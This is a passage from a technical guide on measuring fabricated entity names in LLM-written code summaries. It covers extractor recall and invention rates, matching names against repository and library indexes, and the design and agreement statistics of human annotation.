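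The prompt sensibly leaves out the code. A model given the code as well might replace a wrong name in the summary with the nearest real one, hiding an error the evaluator wants to count.

To test this step, Maharaj and colleagues compared the extracted names with human lists, using Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they share nothing. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64. Both are 2024 models.

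The score lumps together missed names and wrongly added ones, so 0.81 is compatible with several miss rates:

- If the extractor added nothing, it missed 19% of the names.
- If it missed and added equal numbers, it missed about 10%. For example, two lists of 19 names that share 17 have a similarity of 17/21, or 0.81.
- If it missed nothing, all of the disagreement came from added names.

By the same reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Flash has a miss rate of up to 36%, or about 22% if its errors were balanced. These conversions are exact for a single pair of lists but approximate for an average over many summaries.

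Missed names can raise or lower the measured fabrication rate, depending on whether they are real or fabricated. Suppose the summaries name 100 entities, 10 of them fabricated, and the extractor misses 19 and adds none. If it misses real and fabricated names equally often, the measured rate stays at about 10%. If all 19 are real, the rate rises to 10/81, or 12.3%. If the 19 include every fabricated name, the rate falls to zero. The Jaccard score is the same in all three cases, so an evaluator also needs to know the extractor's recall for fabricated names.

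GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both had an F1 of 0.92 for entity types. That score covers only the names a model detected, so it doesn't penalize missed names. Gemini 1.5 Flash could therefore match GPT-4o despite a much lower Jaccard score.

The human lists weren't fully independent either, because annotators started from a machine's list and corrected it, adding missed names and fixing wrong ones. People who work this way tend to miss some of the machine's mistakes. If GPT-4o produced the starting lists, its score of 0.81 is probably somewhat too high.

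### Names that the extractor invents

A language model writes its list of names word by word, so it can include a name that isn't in the summary. Maharaj and colleagues measured how often this happened with the seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, that had written their summaries.

| Extractor | Extracted names not in the summary | Jaccard similarity with GPT's list | Type F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
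| CodeLlama-7B | 35.68% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.59% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Llama3-8B | 6.44% | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 4.87% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Granite-20B | 4.25% | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Granite-34B | 2.45% | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.15% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The last two columns compare these models' output with GPT's, not with human labels. A Jaccard similarity of 0.60 means that Llama3-70B often disagreed with GPT, and it may have been right in some of those cases. The first column is more reliable because a program can check, without a reference list, whether a string occurs in a summary. CodeLlama-7B had a type F1 of 0.84 even though it invented more than a third of the names it extracted, so that score does not measure invention.

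Without a check, names the extractor invents look like errors by the model that wrote the summary. Suppose CodeLlama-7B extracts 1,000 names from another model's summaries. At its measured rate, it invents about 357 of them, and the other 643 come from the summaries. If 10% of those 643 are fabricated, that adds about 64 more false names. Hardly any of the extractor's inventions will match the code, so the evaluator will find about 421 unmatched names, or 42%. The extractor invented about 85% of these. Even a summary model that fabricated nothing would still show an unmatched share of about 36%.

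A filter can fix this by keeping an extracted name only if the string occurs in the summary. In the example, it removes the 357 invented names and leaves 64 of 643, or 10%. Maharaj and colleagues apply such a filter before matching. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar safeguard for ordinary text. Its model was supposed to expand names that an earlier step had marked, but it sometimes expanded phrases that weren't in the text, so the researchers kept only exact matches with the marked names.

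Exact matching has some side effects:

- **It can delete a valid find.** If the summary mentions a "job database" and the extractor returns "JobDatabase", the filter removes what may be a fabricated entity. The prompt should tell the model to copy each name exactly, and the evaluator should read a sample of what the filter drops.
- **It can let an invention through.** A simple search for "int" succeeds in any summary that contains "print" or "pointer". The filter should look for whole words, while ignoring backticks and brackets.
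- **It can't remove ordinary words.** If the extractor wrongly treats "list" as a class, the word is in the summary and passes.

Maharaj and colleagues had a related problem finding the sentences that mention a given entity. Prompted models skipped some sentences, altered others and made some up, so the researchers used string matching instead. If a program can do part of the job exactly, it's better not to give that part to a model. In *Hidden Entity Detection from GitHub Leveraging Large Language Models*, Gan, Blum and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about web addresses in readme files. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, missed some addresses, invented others and did worse than regular expressions can.

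### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of software text are encouraging, though none tests code summaries. In *Towards Refining Developer Questions using LLM-Based Named Entity Recognition*, Fathollahzadeh, El Mezouar and colleagues (2025) prompted Mixtral 8x7B, a model from 2023, to find 28 types of software entity in developers' chat messages. On 400 hand-labeled questions, it reached 88% precision, 85% recall and an F1 of 86%. That F1 looks better than SoftNER's 79%, but the two were tested on different texts and entity types. Mixtral was weaker on libraries and in-line code, and it mislabeled "go" as the programming language in messages about travel.

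Prompted models don't always outperform rules. In *Who's Who?*, Fuchss, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to find component names in software architecture documents. Their method reached an F1 of 0.81, on par with an older rule-based method. The score measures whether the method linked sentences to the right components, so it reflects matching as well as extraction.

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On a standard news dataset, the best model reached an F1 of 93.85, compared with 93.64 for the best traditional tagger. On biomedical text, the best open model trailed the best tagger by 4 points. The same models did far worse when they were given only five examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, so the high scores don't apply to an ordinary prompted extractor.

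The two kinds of extractor also made different mistakes. Missed names accounted for 45.5% of one traditional tagger's errors but only 13.7% of the errors of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model more often chose the wrong type or marked something that wasn't a name. Those errors are less harmful when counting fabrications, because a wrongly extracted word usually ends up among the unmatched names, where a person can discard it, while finding a missed name requires rereading the summary. Neither model returned any names that weren't in the text.

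The output format can matter more than the choice of model. When Zhan and colleagues had models copy the sentence and tag each name, the average F1 on two general datasets was 91.7 to 91.9, depending on the tag style. The average was only 53.9 when the models had to give each name's start and end character positions. With tagged text, a program can also strip the tags and check that the model hasn't changed the summary.

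The wording of the prompt matters too. *CodeNER* (2025) found that writing the instructions as program code raised GPT-4's F1 by 18.3 points on one dataset but lowered it on two others. Some rules in published prompts would also cause names to be missed here. *Explore-Construct-Filter* (2025) tells its model to ignore variables and return no names with spaces, which suits its purpose but would exclude jobStatus and "prepared statement".

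The most recent models in these studies did surprisingly badly on medical notes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find every medical term and give its code in a standard vocabulary. Precision was 68% to 72%, but recall was only 32% to 55%. Asking for character positions again made results worse, and Claude Opus 4.6's precision fell from 68% to 2%.

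The recall figures are probably too low. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used that product to relabel the test data, which they acknowledge favors it. The test documents also have about 354 labels each, while a code summary has far fewer names to find. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a newer model finds everything.

The models also invented 11% to 19% of the medical codes they returned without a lookup step, but almost none when they chose from a list of retrieved candidates. An evaluator should therefore ask an extractor only for what the summary contains, and look up details such as a class's full package path in the code.

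These studies suggest that invented extractions are now a smaller problem, at least with capable or fine-tuned models, but the filter takes so little effort that there is no reason to drop it. Missed names remain a concern. The 2024 figure of 0.81 is still the closest evidence for code summaries. The best models of late 2026 may well do better, and an evaluator can check this in a day or two.

### Testing an extractor on one's own summaries

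1. **Draw a sample.** Take about 50 summaries, spread evenly over the models under comparison. At 8 names each, that gives 400 names, enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because errors cluster.
2. **Label from scratch.** Two people mark every name without seeing the extractor's output, using the study's rules for types and spans, and then settle their differences. They should expect some: Fathollahzadeh and colleagues' annotators had an agreement of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, before they refined their guidelines.
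3. **Run the extractor with the final prompt.** Save the output before and after the filter, and record the share of names that the filter removes.
4. **Score the names that remain.** Gan and colleagues distinguish an exact match, where the name's boundaries are right, from a strict one, where the type is right too. Report precision and recall for both. A partial match, such as "Hub" for "Hub database", shouldn't count as correct.
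5. **Split recall by summarizing model and by whether the name is in the code.** A large gap between models can distort their ranking. Lower recall for names that aren't in the code means that the fabrication rate will be too low, and the human sample will have to correct it.
6. **Plant some fabricated names.** If 10% of the 400 names are fabricated, there are only 40 to test on, and the margin of error for their recall is about 9 points. To get more, replace one real name in each of 100 other summaries with an invented one, writing some as identifiers and some as plain words, and count how many the extractor finds.
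7. **Fix what fails, then test again on new summaries.** A score from the summaries used to improve the prompt will be too high. After that, keep the prompt and the model version unchanged for the whole study.

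## Matching the extracted names to the code

A program checks whether each name the extractor lists from a summary exists by looking it up in the reference code, which is the source code plus an index of names from the rest of the repository and its libraries. The program can miss a genuine name if the index is incomplete or the summary spells the name differently, and it can match an invented name if something else in the code has the same name.

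### Building the list of genuine names

Maharaj and colleagues list the names in each Java method by running it through javalang, a Python package that builds the syntax tree and labels each name as a class, variable, function and so on. The list contains nothing from outside the method.

The method getString, from their data, shows how an exact search of a method's code can miss a real name. Its only statement calls getObject on a variable named resultSet, and Granite-20B's summary mentions "the ResultSet object". ResultSet, with a capital R, is a real Java interface for database results and presumably the variable's type. But the variable is declared elsewhere in the class, so the search finds no ResultSet in the method and wrongly flags the name as fabricated.

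About 86% of the functions in the benchmark that Bae and colleagues built for ReFEree depend on code outside themselves. A summary that only names a called function won't cause a false alarm, because that name appears in the calling code. A summary that describes the inside of the called function can cause one. For example, a Python function in their data, where_filters, calls a helper named path_with_removed_args. According to a model's summary, the helper relies on a function called should_exclude, but the real name is should_remove. Checking the summary against a list of names from where_filters alone would flag should_exclude, but it would also have flagged the correct name.

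A fuller list has several layers:

- every name in the method's own syntax tree, including parameters and local variables
- the classes, functions, methods, fields and constants defined in the rest of the repository
- inherited members, which are the methods and fields that a class takes over from its parent class and that may appear nowhere in its own file
- the public names in the standard library and in the packages the project uses
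- file names, if the study counts them.

The names used for matching should not include local variables from other functions. If an unrelated method had a variable called jobStatus, including it would make the jobStatus that Granite-20B invented in its getJobID summary look real.

File names are harder to match because source code rarely gives a file's full path. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) add every ending of the path to their list, so path/to/file.py can also match as to/file.py or file.py, each with or without a leading slash.

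### How four systems build their lists

The Entity Tracing Framework (ETF) checks names against only the method, while DocAgent checks them against the whole repository. In DocAgent, Yang and colleagues parse every file and build a graph of its functions, methods and classes, with links for calls, inheritance, attribute access and imports. The graph leaves out external libraries, which is reasonable because the extraction prompt excludes the common ones, but any library name that the extractor returns by mistake will look invented. Real attributes might also have nothing to match, because the extractor is prompted to return them but the graph's nodes are functions, methods and classes.

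ReFEree also builds a graph of the whole project. Each node is an entity, stored with its code, and the links record where a variable gets its value, what it refers to, what type it has and which class a class inherits from. For each entity in the function, a program follows these links to a definition:

1. If the links lead to an import statement and the imported module is part of the project, the program searches that module's file for the exact name.
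2. If the module comes from outside the project, the program searches a prepared collection of library documentation.
3. If there is no import, the definition is in the same file as the function.

The search stops one dependency step from the function because a second step slightly lowered ReFEree's agreement with human ratings. Bae and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant context. That limit suits ReFEree, which passes the definitions to a language model for judgment. An evaluator who only checks whether a name exists has less reason to stop there, since a class two steps away still exists in the code.

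In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) built the most detailed library list of the four. Their tool checks generated code rather than summaries, specifically code that replaces outdated calls to Android's libraries. They converted the official Android specification into a table of each class's constants and methods, including inherited ones, with the methods' parameter types.

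Organizing the table by class catches errors that a plain list of names would miss. In one example, a model wrote code that called the method setStreamType on an AudioAttributes.Builder object, but that method belongs to a different class, AudioManager. The same code used a constant, CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM, that doesn't exist at all, so even a plain list would have caught it.

Tileria and colleagues tested the tool on 51 migration tasks with code from two 2024 models. It raised no false alarms and caught 73% of the hallucinated cases from one model and 90% from the other. It mainly missed wrong argument types and invented methods that had the same name as a real one but different parameters. GPT-5 mini, given the same job, had a precision of only 67% and 50%. The test is small and covers only Android, but it suggests that looking names up is more reliable than asking a model whether they exist.

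| System | What it checks | Source of genuine names | What the list lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETF | Code summaries | The method | Anything defined elsewhere |
| DocAgent | Docstrings | The repository's functions, methods and classes | External libraries |
| ReFEree | Code summaries | The function, definitions one step away and library documentation | Project code further away |
| Hallucination Inspector | Generated code | The Android specification | The project's own code |

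An evaluator of code summaries would do best to combine a repository index like DocAgent's with a library table like the Inspector's. Checking a method against its class is harder in prose, though, because a summary may mention setStreamType without naming its class. If the summary names the class, the program should look up the pair. Otherwise, it can try the classes that the summarized method uses.

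### A matching procedure

The program should try the strictest comparison first and loosen it only for names that remain unmatched:

1. **Look for the exact string** among the names in the method.
2. **Remove markup and brackets.** `getJobID()` in backticks becomes getJobID.
3. **Normalize case and word breaks.** With capitals, spaces, underscores and hyphens gone, "prepared statement" and PreparedStatement both become preparedstatement.
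4. **Resolve qualified names**, which include the owner of a member, as in StringUtils.isEmpty. Find the owner first, then check that it has that member.
5. **Look in the repository and the libraries**, again starting with the exact string.
6. **Send whatever remains to a person**, along with the closest names in the code.

The program should compare types as well as names at every step, and keep searching if the name fits but the type doesn't. For example, ResultSet matches the variable resultSet at step 3, but the summary describes a type of object, so the search continues to step 5 and finds the real interface. If no step finds the right type, the program sends the name to a person with a note about the mismatch. It should also record the step at which each name matched, so that the evaluator can later see which steps accepted fabricated names.

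Step 2 needs a boundary on both sides of the name. Maharaj and colleagues' published string rules ignore backticks and allow for brackets, but they accept a string with a space before or after it. Taken literally, that rule would let "int" match the end of "print".

Step 4 matters more as the index grows. ReFEree's benchmark includes a summary that the researchers asked a model to get wrong. It mentions a StringUtils method called isNullOrEmpty, but the real method is isEmpty. Guava, a popular Java library from Google, has an isNullOrEmpty method in its Strings class. If the index includes Guava and the program looks up the method without its class, the invented method passes.

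### Looking up libraries

The detector in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026), which also works on generated code, checks packages in a sensible order. It checks the standard library, the project's own modules and its declared dependencies before it queries the public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). This separates packages that don't exist from real ones that the project doesn't declare.

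Finding a package in the registry shouldn't count as a match for a summary, because the program may not use that package. An attacker may even have registered it under a name that LLMs invent, a practice called slopsquatting. A person should check whether the summary presents the package as one of the program's dependencies.

Package names also cause false alarms. Python code imports the package PyYAML as yaml and opencv-python as cv2, and a summary could use either name. Mothukuri and Parizi's detector treats the import name as the package name, so it can get these cases wrong. An evaluator can avoid this with a table of known pairs. Projects also define their own shortcuts. In one web application, the detector had to exclude 98 imports that began with "@/components/ui", a shortcut to the project's own files.

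An incomplete source for the library list can also cause false flags. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) checked generated code against a list built from the docstrings of Python libraries. The check wrongly flagged tf.int32, a real data type in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the docstrings didn't supply that name. Loading the installed library and listing its members would have found it.

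### Genuine names that fail to match

Some false alarms remain even with a good index. In one of Maharaj and colleagues' examples, a Java method called writeShort only calls another method of the same name with different parameters. Mistral-7B's summary included a longer version of the code. The extra detail may have been accurate, but it wasn't in the snippet, so the framework treated its entities as unmatched.

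A repository index that stores parameter types would help here, since a program could then tell the two writeShort methods apart. But if Mistral-7B guessed at the other method's code and made up variable names, those names would not exist anywhere in the repository, even if the logic was right. A strict evaluator would count them as fabricated, because the summary introduced the code as "a more detailed look at the implementation".

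An exact comparison will also flag CodeLlama-7B's "prepared statement". Normalizing case and spaces fixes this if the extractor returned the phrase.

A summary can also go out of date. Tan and colleagues found that the documentation of 28.9% of the popular GitHub projects they checked still mentioned at least one code element that developers had deleted. In Google's glog project, a developer had renamed DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE to DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE without updating the documentation. If an evaluator compares a summary with a newer version of the code than the model read, a renamed element will look like a fabrication, so the index should come from the version the model read.

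Maharaj and colleagues don't report how many of their unmatched names were invented. Between 9% and 20% of each model's names were unmatched, but annotators marked only about 3% of the items in the labeled data as incorrect, including false descriptions of real entities. If those labels covered unmatched names too, most of the unmatched names must have been real, but it isn't clear whether the labels covered them.

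### Invented names that find a match

Looser matching removes false alarms but misses more fabrications. The table compares four matching rules on six names from Maharaj and colleagues' examples. The first three rules search only the method, while the last uses the full procedure with repository and library indexes.

| Name in the summary | Genuine? | Exact name | Case and spaces ignored | Part of a longer name accepted | Full procedure |
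|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prepared statement" | Yes | Flagged | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| ResultSet | Yes | Flagged | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| jobId | Yes, according to the study | Flagged | Flagged | Matched | Sent to a person |
| jobStatus | No | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Sent to a person |
| Hub | No | Flagged | Flagged | Matched | Sent to a person |
| int16, as a data type | No | Matched | Matched | Matched | Sent to a person |

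On six hand-picked names, exact matching raises three false alarms and misses one fabrication, while accepting parts of names raises no false alarms but misses two fabrications. Six hand-picked names can't be used to estimate how often each error happens, but they do show that looser matching reduces false alarms and misses more fabrications.

Hub is correctly flagged, since the model seems to have inferred the "Hub" API from the name HubException. A program that looks for whole names flags Hub, but one that accepts parts of names doesn't, because it finds Hub inside HubException. The study calls the API non-existent, though the method's code alone can't quite prove that. A project with a HubException may well have a Hub class elsewhere, which the repository lookup would find.

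Hub and jobId both appear in the code only inside longer names (getJobID, for jobId), so it's hard for one string rule to treat Hub as invented and jobId as valid. Matching whole names is safer because a person then reviews jobId and can decide whether the summary presents it as a variable or just uses it as shorthand for the job's ID.

The Hub summary also lists "squid:s1166" and "squid:s1172" among the "key entities" that the method interacts with. They look like rule numbers that Java programmers put in annotations to silence warnings from Sonar's code checker. If so, the strings are probably in the code and would match. The mistake would then be describing warning labels as things the method interacts with.

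Maharaj and colleagues suggest fuzzy matching, which accepts names that are merely similar, as a future improvement. A common measure is

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer name).

A fuzzy matcher is likely to accept the errors that the evaluator wants to count, because models tend to invent names that resemble real ones. The invented CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM scores 0.68 against the real CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC, and should_exclude scores 0.57 against should_remove. The names getString and setString score 0.89, even though one reads a value and the other writes one. With case ignored, "prepared statement" and PreparedStatement score 0.94, but step 3 already handles that pair. Fuzzy matching is more useful for suggesting candidates to the person at step 6.

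### Matching on type as well as name

The invented data type int16 has exactly the same name as the real method, so catching the error requires matching on type rather than a stricter spelling rule. The ETF already has the types to compare, since the extractor gives one for each name in the summary and javalang gives one for each name in the code. But Maharaj and colleagues describe their matching as string-based, so it would presumably miss the int16 error.

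The type lookup has to use the right language. Go and NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, both have an int16 type. In a repository that mixes languages, a shared index could match the invented Java int16 to a real type in another language.

Comparing types adds false alarms of its own. GPT-4o's F1 for entity types was 0.92, so very roughly 8% of its types would be wrong. With 90 real names, that would mean about 7 extra alarms, possibly more than the number of fabrications that the comparison catches. Merging types that overlap should reduce this. For example, an extractor could reasonably call PreparedStatement either a class or a data type. Three groups are enough for most purposes:

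- classes, interfaces and data types
- functions and methods
- variables, parameters and fields.

The int16 error still stands out under this grouping, because functions and data types are in different groups.

A person should review type mismatches before they are counted as fabrications. In the int16 example, the summary says that the method adds a column "of data type int16", and the code does create an object called ColumnInt16. A generous reader might take int16 to mean the kind of column in the table, not a Java type. Maharaj and colleagues read it as an invented Java type and warn that it could mislead a novice. Their reading seems more likely, but a program can't settle the question by comparing labels.

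### Languages without good parsers

The methods above need a parser to list the names in the code. Maharaj and colleagues warn that suitable parsers may be unavailable for languages such as COBOL and Perl. An evaluator can instead search the repository's files as plain text, which works for any programming language. Tan and colleagues did this for documentation written before language models became common. They used regular expressions to collect names from the documentation, then counted exact, case-sensitive, whole-word matches in the files.

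A text search is a weaker check. It can match a name in an old comment even if the code no longer uses it, and it can't tell a function from a data type, so int16 would pass as a function. Common words and project names almost always match. In the vue-cli project, "vue" had around 200 matches in each version that Tan and colleagues list, so a summary that invented a function called vue would pass. Removing comments first, if their format is simple enough, and having a person check common words would help with some of these problems.

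### Names created at run time

Even a good parser only finds names that are written in the source code. A Python program can add a method to a class while it runs, and Java tools such as Lombok generate methods during compilation. A summary may correctly mention such a method, but the parser won't find it in any source file.

Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. Bae and colleagues say that features of this kind made up only 0.07% of the entities in their benchmark. Miranda-Pena and colleagues are less optimistic about static analysis, which examines code without running it. They reviewed 600 library hallucinations in Python code written by models from 2024 or earlier and judged that static methods could catch at most 77%, 70.5% or 48.5% of them, depending on the benchmark. In one of their examples, the type of object a calculation on a table returns depends on how many columns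 the table has, so the type can't be determined from the code alone.

The two findings are compatible because Bae and colleagues counted all the entities in their benchmark, while Miranda-Pena and colleagues looked only at code that had failed, often because of a wrong type or unclear instructions rather than an invented name. For most summaries, 0.07% is probably closer to the truth, but the rate could be much higher in a project that relies heavily on generated methods. There, the evaluator can build the index from the compiled program, or load the program in an isolated environment and list the members of each class.

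## Having people check the entities

After the automatic comparison, people decide which names are fabricated. This is slow work for experts, and how an evaluator organizes it can change the result.

### How the ETF study labeled its summaries

For the Entity Tracing Framework (ETF), Maharaj and colleagues recruited eight volunteers who had at least a master's degree in computer science and, on average, more than four years of Java experience. The annotators worked through each summary in three steps:

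1. **Correct the list of names.** They corrected a machine's list of the entities in the summary, choosing each type from a menu.
2. **Judge each description.** For every pair of an entity and a sentence about it, they chose CORRECT if the sentence described the code correctly, INCORRECT if it didn't, and IRRELEVANT if the sentence wasn't about that entity.
3. **Rate the whole summary.** GOOD meant almost no hallucination, FAIR meant that part of the summary was hallucinated, and POOR meant that most of it was.

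The researchers later used the annotators' feedback to draw up a list of causes, such as name bias, and the annotators assigned one to each hallucination.

The seven models each summarized 600 methods, for a total of 4,200 summaries. Checking one summary took 30 minutes or more on average, often because the annotators had to search for documentation online. Checking them all would have taken at least 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person, so the researchers randomly sampled about a tenth. About half of the sampled summaries had a second review, which brings the total to more than 300 hours at the same pace.

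| Label | Entity–sentence pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CORRECT | 9,024 | 90.84% |
| INCORRECT | 303 | 3.05% |
| IRRELEVANT | 606 | 6.11% |
| Total | 9,933 | 100% |

The study's table of results lists 411 summaries, but its account of the labeling lists 441. Either one figure is a typing error or the researchers dropped 30 summaries. The difference has little effect on the share of summaries that were hallucinated, since 130 is 31.6% of 411 and 29.5% of 441.

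Summaries rated FAIR or POOR had an average of 1.33 entities marked as hallucinated, which the researchers use to justify their threshold of one per summary. Yet the 130 hallucinated summaries average 2.3 INCORRECT pairs. The 1.33 may be a count of distinct entities rather than pairs. Annotators may also have rated some summaries as faulty without marking any entity in them, which could easily happen with an error like the invented database in the getJobID summary, since it has no name to mark.

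The three labels don't separate a fabricated entity from a misdescribed one, which makes them less useful for counting fabrications. An annotator judging a sentence about the invented jobStatus could only choose INCORRECT, the same label they would give a false statement about the real getJobID.

The study is unclear about whether the annotators labeled names that didn't match the code. Its account of the labeling refers to every code entity detected in a summary, which would include jobStatus. But the guidelines define IRRELEVANT in terms of the "mapped entity", and the framework, as described, pairs only entities that matched the code. Anyone with the released dataset can check by searching each method for the entities labeled in its summary. If all of them are there, the annotators saw only matched names, and the 3.05% provides almost no information about fabrication.

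### Measuring agreement between checkers

Raw agreement between two people has the same weakness as accuracy: checkers who call nearly everything real will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each checker handed out labels at random, at his or her own overall rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

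Suppose two checkers judge 100 names. Each calls 10 of them fabricated, and they agree on 7 of those. They also agree that 87 names are real, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.94. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the names. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, alpha is also 0.67. Its advantage is flexibility. It works with any number of checkers, allows for missing answers, and can treat a gap of one point on a five-point scale as less serious than a gap of four.

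In the ETF study, two separate groups of annotators reviewed 4,354 of the pairs, and two further people settled the conflicts. Kappa was 0.72, which Maharaj and colleagues take as high agreement. They don't give the raw agreement, but the label rates allow an estimate. If both groups used the three labels at the overall rates, then

p_e = 0.9084² + 0.0305² + 0.0611² ≈ 0.830

p_o = 0.830 + 0.72 × (1 − 0.830) ≈ 0.952.

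The groups agreed on about 95% of the pairs and disagreed on about 5%. Because only 3% of the labels were INCORRECT, disagreements outnumbered errors, which makes the high agreement rate less reassuring.

Each group would have marked about 133 pairs as INCORRECT, and the two groups would have disagreed on about 207 pairs. Kappa doesn't show which labels the disagreements involved. The groups could have found the same 133 errors, if every disagreement was between CORRECT and IRRELEVANT, or had only about 29 errors in common, if every disagreement involved INCORRECT.

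A study should therefore report agreement on the rare label separately:

agreement on a label = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of items to which both checkers gave the label, and b and c are the numbers to which only one of them did. This is the same as the F1 of one checker measured against the other. In the 100-name example, agreement is 97% on real names but only 70% on fabricated ones. For INCORRECT in the ETF data, the published figures are compatible with anything from 22% to 100%. Printing the full table of one group's labels against the other's would have removed the doubt.

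### People editing labels that models proposed

Bae and colleagues labeled far more text for ReFEree by having ChatGPT propose every label. They covered 2,055 summaries and the 11,804 sentences in them. ChatGPT labeled each item in three roles (code editor, code reviewer and original author), and the majority answer became the candidate label. The model calls cost about $1,100.

Three people then reviewed each candidate. They kept it unchanged if at least two of them agreed with it, and changed it if at least two revised it to the same label. They also rated whole summaries on a five-point scale, and discussed any case where all three gave different ratings.

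It takes two votes to overturn a candidate label, so errors that are hard to spot can easily survive. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a given wrong label, independently of the others, at least one of the three will notice it 78% of the time, but two or more will do so only 35% of the time. One model playing all three roles also offers less protection than three different models would, because it will probably repeat many of its mistakes from role to role.

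Alpha was 0.74 for summaries and averaged 0.84 for sentences, both higher than ETF's kappa. This isn't good evidence that the labels are better, because the three reviewers all started from the same proposals, which makes them more likely to agree even when the proposals are wrong.

The share of errors also differs. Bae and colleagues asked ChatGPT to put mistakes into the summaries, and at least 37% of the Python sentences have a name error. At that rate, the 95% raw agreement estimated for ETF would give a kappa of about 0.90 instead of 0.72, even if the checkers were no more careful.

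The same caution applies to Hallu-Eval, a newer set of code summaries with manual hallucination labels from *Hallucinations in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers altered some of the code to provoke errors, which raised one model's hallucination rate from 17% to 97%. Anyone who relabels part of the set should calculate agreement separately for original and altered code.

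Bae and colleagues tested whether the proposals had biased their reviewers by comparing the results with labels that people produced from scratch. The two matched in 89.5% of cases and never differed by more than one point. They report an average gap of 0.105 points among the mismatched cases, but on a scale of whole numbers a mismatch can't be smaller than one point. The 0.105 must be the average over all cases, so it adds no information beyond the 10.5% mismatch rate.

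This is reassuring for an overall score, but we can't conclude much from it about rare names, because a checker can miss one invented class and still give the summary the same score out of five.

### Letting checkers answer "unsure"

Neither protocol let people answer that they couldn't tell. That was a problem in the ETF study, where nearly all the annotators found it hard to judge sentences about functions that the method calls but doesn't define.

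Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, built the option into a decision tree. They studied two kinds of text that models write about changes to code: review comments, which point out problems, and commit messages, which describe the change. The annotator answers up to three questions:

1. Does the text mean the same as the one a developer wrote? If so, it isn't a hallucination.
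2. If not, does it clearly conflict with the code, the task or itself? If the annotator can't tell without checking further facts about the project, the answer is "unsure".
3. If there is a conflict, what kind is it? If there isn't, is the text informative?

The people checking the entities often answered "unsure", and the last column of the table adds these cases to the hallucinated ones. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

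| Model and text | Hallucinated | Unsure | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCT5, review comments | 47.0% | 22.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, review comments | 46.2% | 41.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, review comments | 42.8% | 43.2% | 86.0% |
| CCT5, commit messages | 19.5% | 5.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, commit messages | 21.6% | 16.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, commit messages | 14.2% | 15.3% | 29.5% |

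For review comments, CCT5 has the highest confirmed rate but the lowest maximum possible rate. Forcing the annotators to answer yes or no would have hidden this and made the ranking of the models depend on guesses.

Liu and colleagues found four recurring reasons for the answer. One, which is directly relevant here, was that the text mentioned a function, default value or other item that wasn't visible in the changed lines. For example, a comment might depend on whether "XSS" is the name of a header. The other reasons were that the text could refer to several places in the code, that it was too vague to understand, and that the human-written text used for comparison was unclear.

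Checkers with access to the whole repository could resolve many of the cases about unseen functions. The annotators saw only fragments of code, so their "cannot tell" rate of 22% to 43% is probably much higher than an evaluator of code summaries should expect. If "cannot tell" is still common after checkers have searched the repository and its libraries, the reference code is probably incomplete.

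The study also gives a realistic idea of how well people agree at first. Two of the researchers labeled 150 items in a pilot round, and their kappa was 0.36 for review comments and 0.30 for commit messages. A senior researcher settled the disagreements and explained each decision, and the team used those explanations to improve the guidelines. In a second round of 150, kappa rose to 0.56 and 0.38.

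After discussion, kappa was 0.98 and 0.96. These values show that the annotators could agree on an answer, but not that either would have reached it alone, so a study should publish the kappa from before discussion.

### When people see the machine's answer first

Both ETF and ReFEree had people start from a machine's output, which saves effort but risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. No controlled study has tested for anchoring on names in code summaries, but a study of doctors' notes tested something similar.

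In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians mark medical concepts in notes and link each one to a standard vocabulary. Some started from a blank note, while others started from one that the system had already filled in with suggestions. The suggestions covered 76% of the concepts, mostly the easy ones.

| Median result | With suggestions | Without |
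|---|---|---|
| Concepts found, where the system had suggested them correctly | Over 99% | 89% |
| Concepts found, where it had suggested nothing | 58% | 74% |
| Compound terms among these | 31% | 64% |
| Time to label a correctly suggested concept | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |

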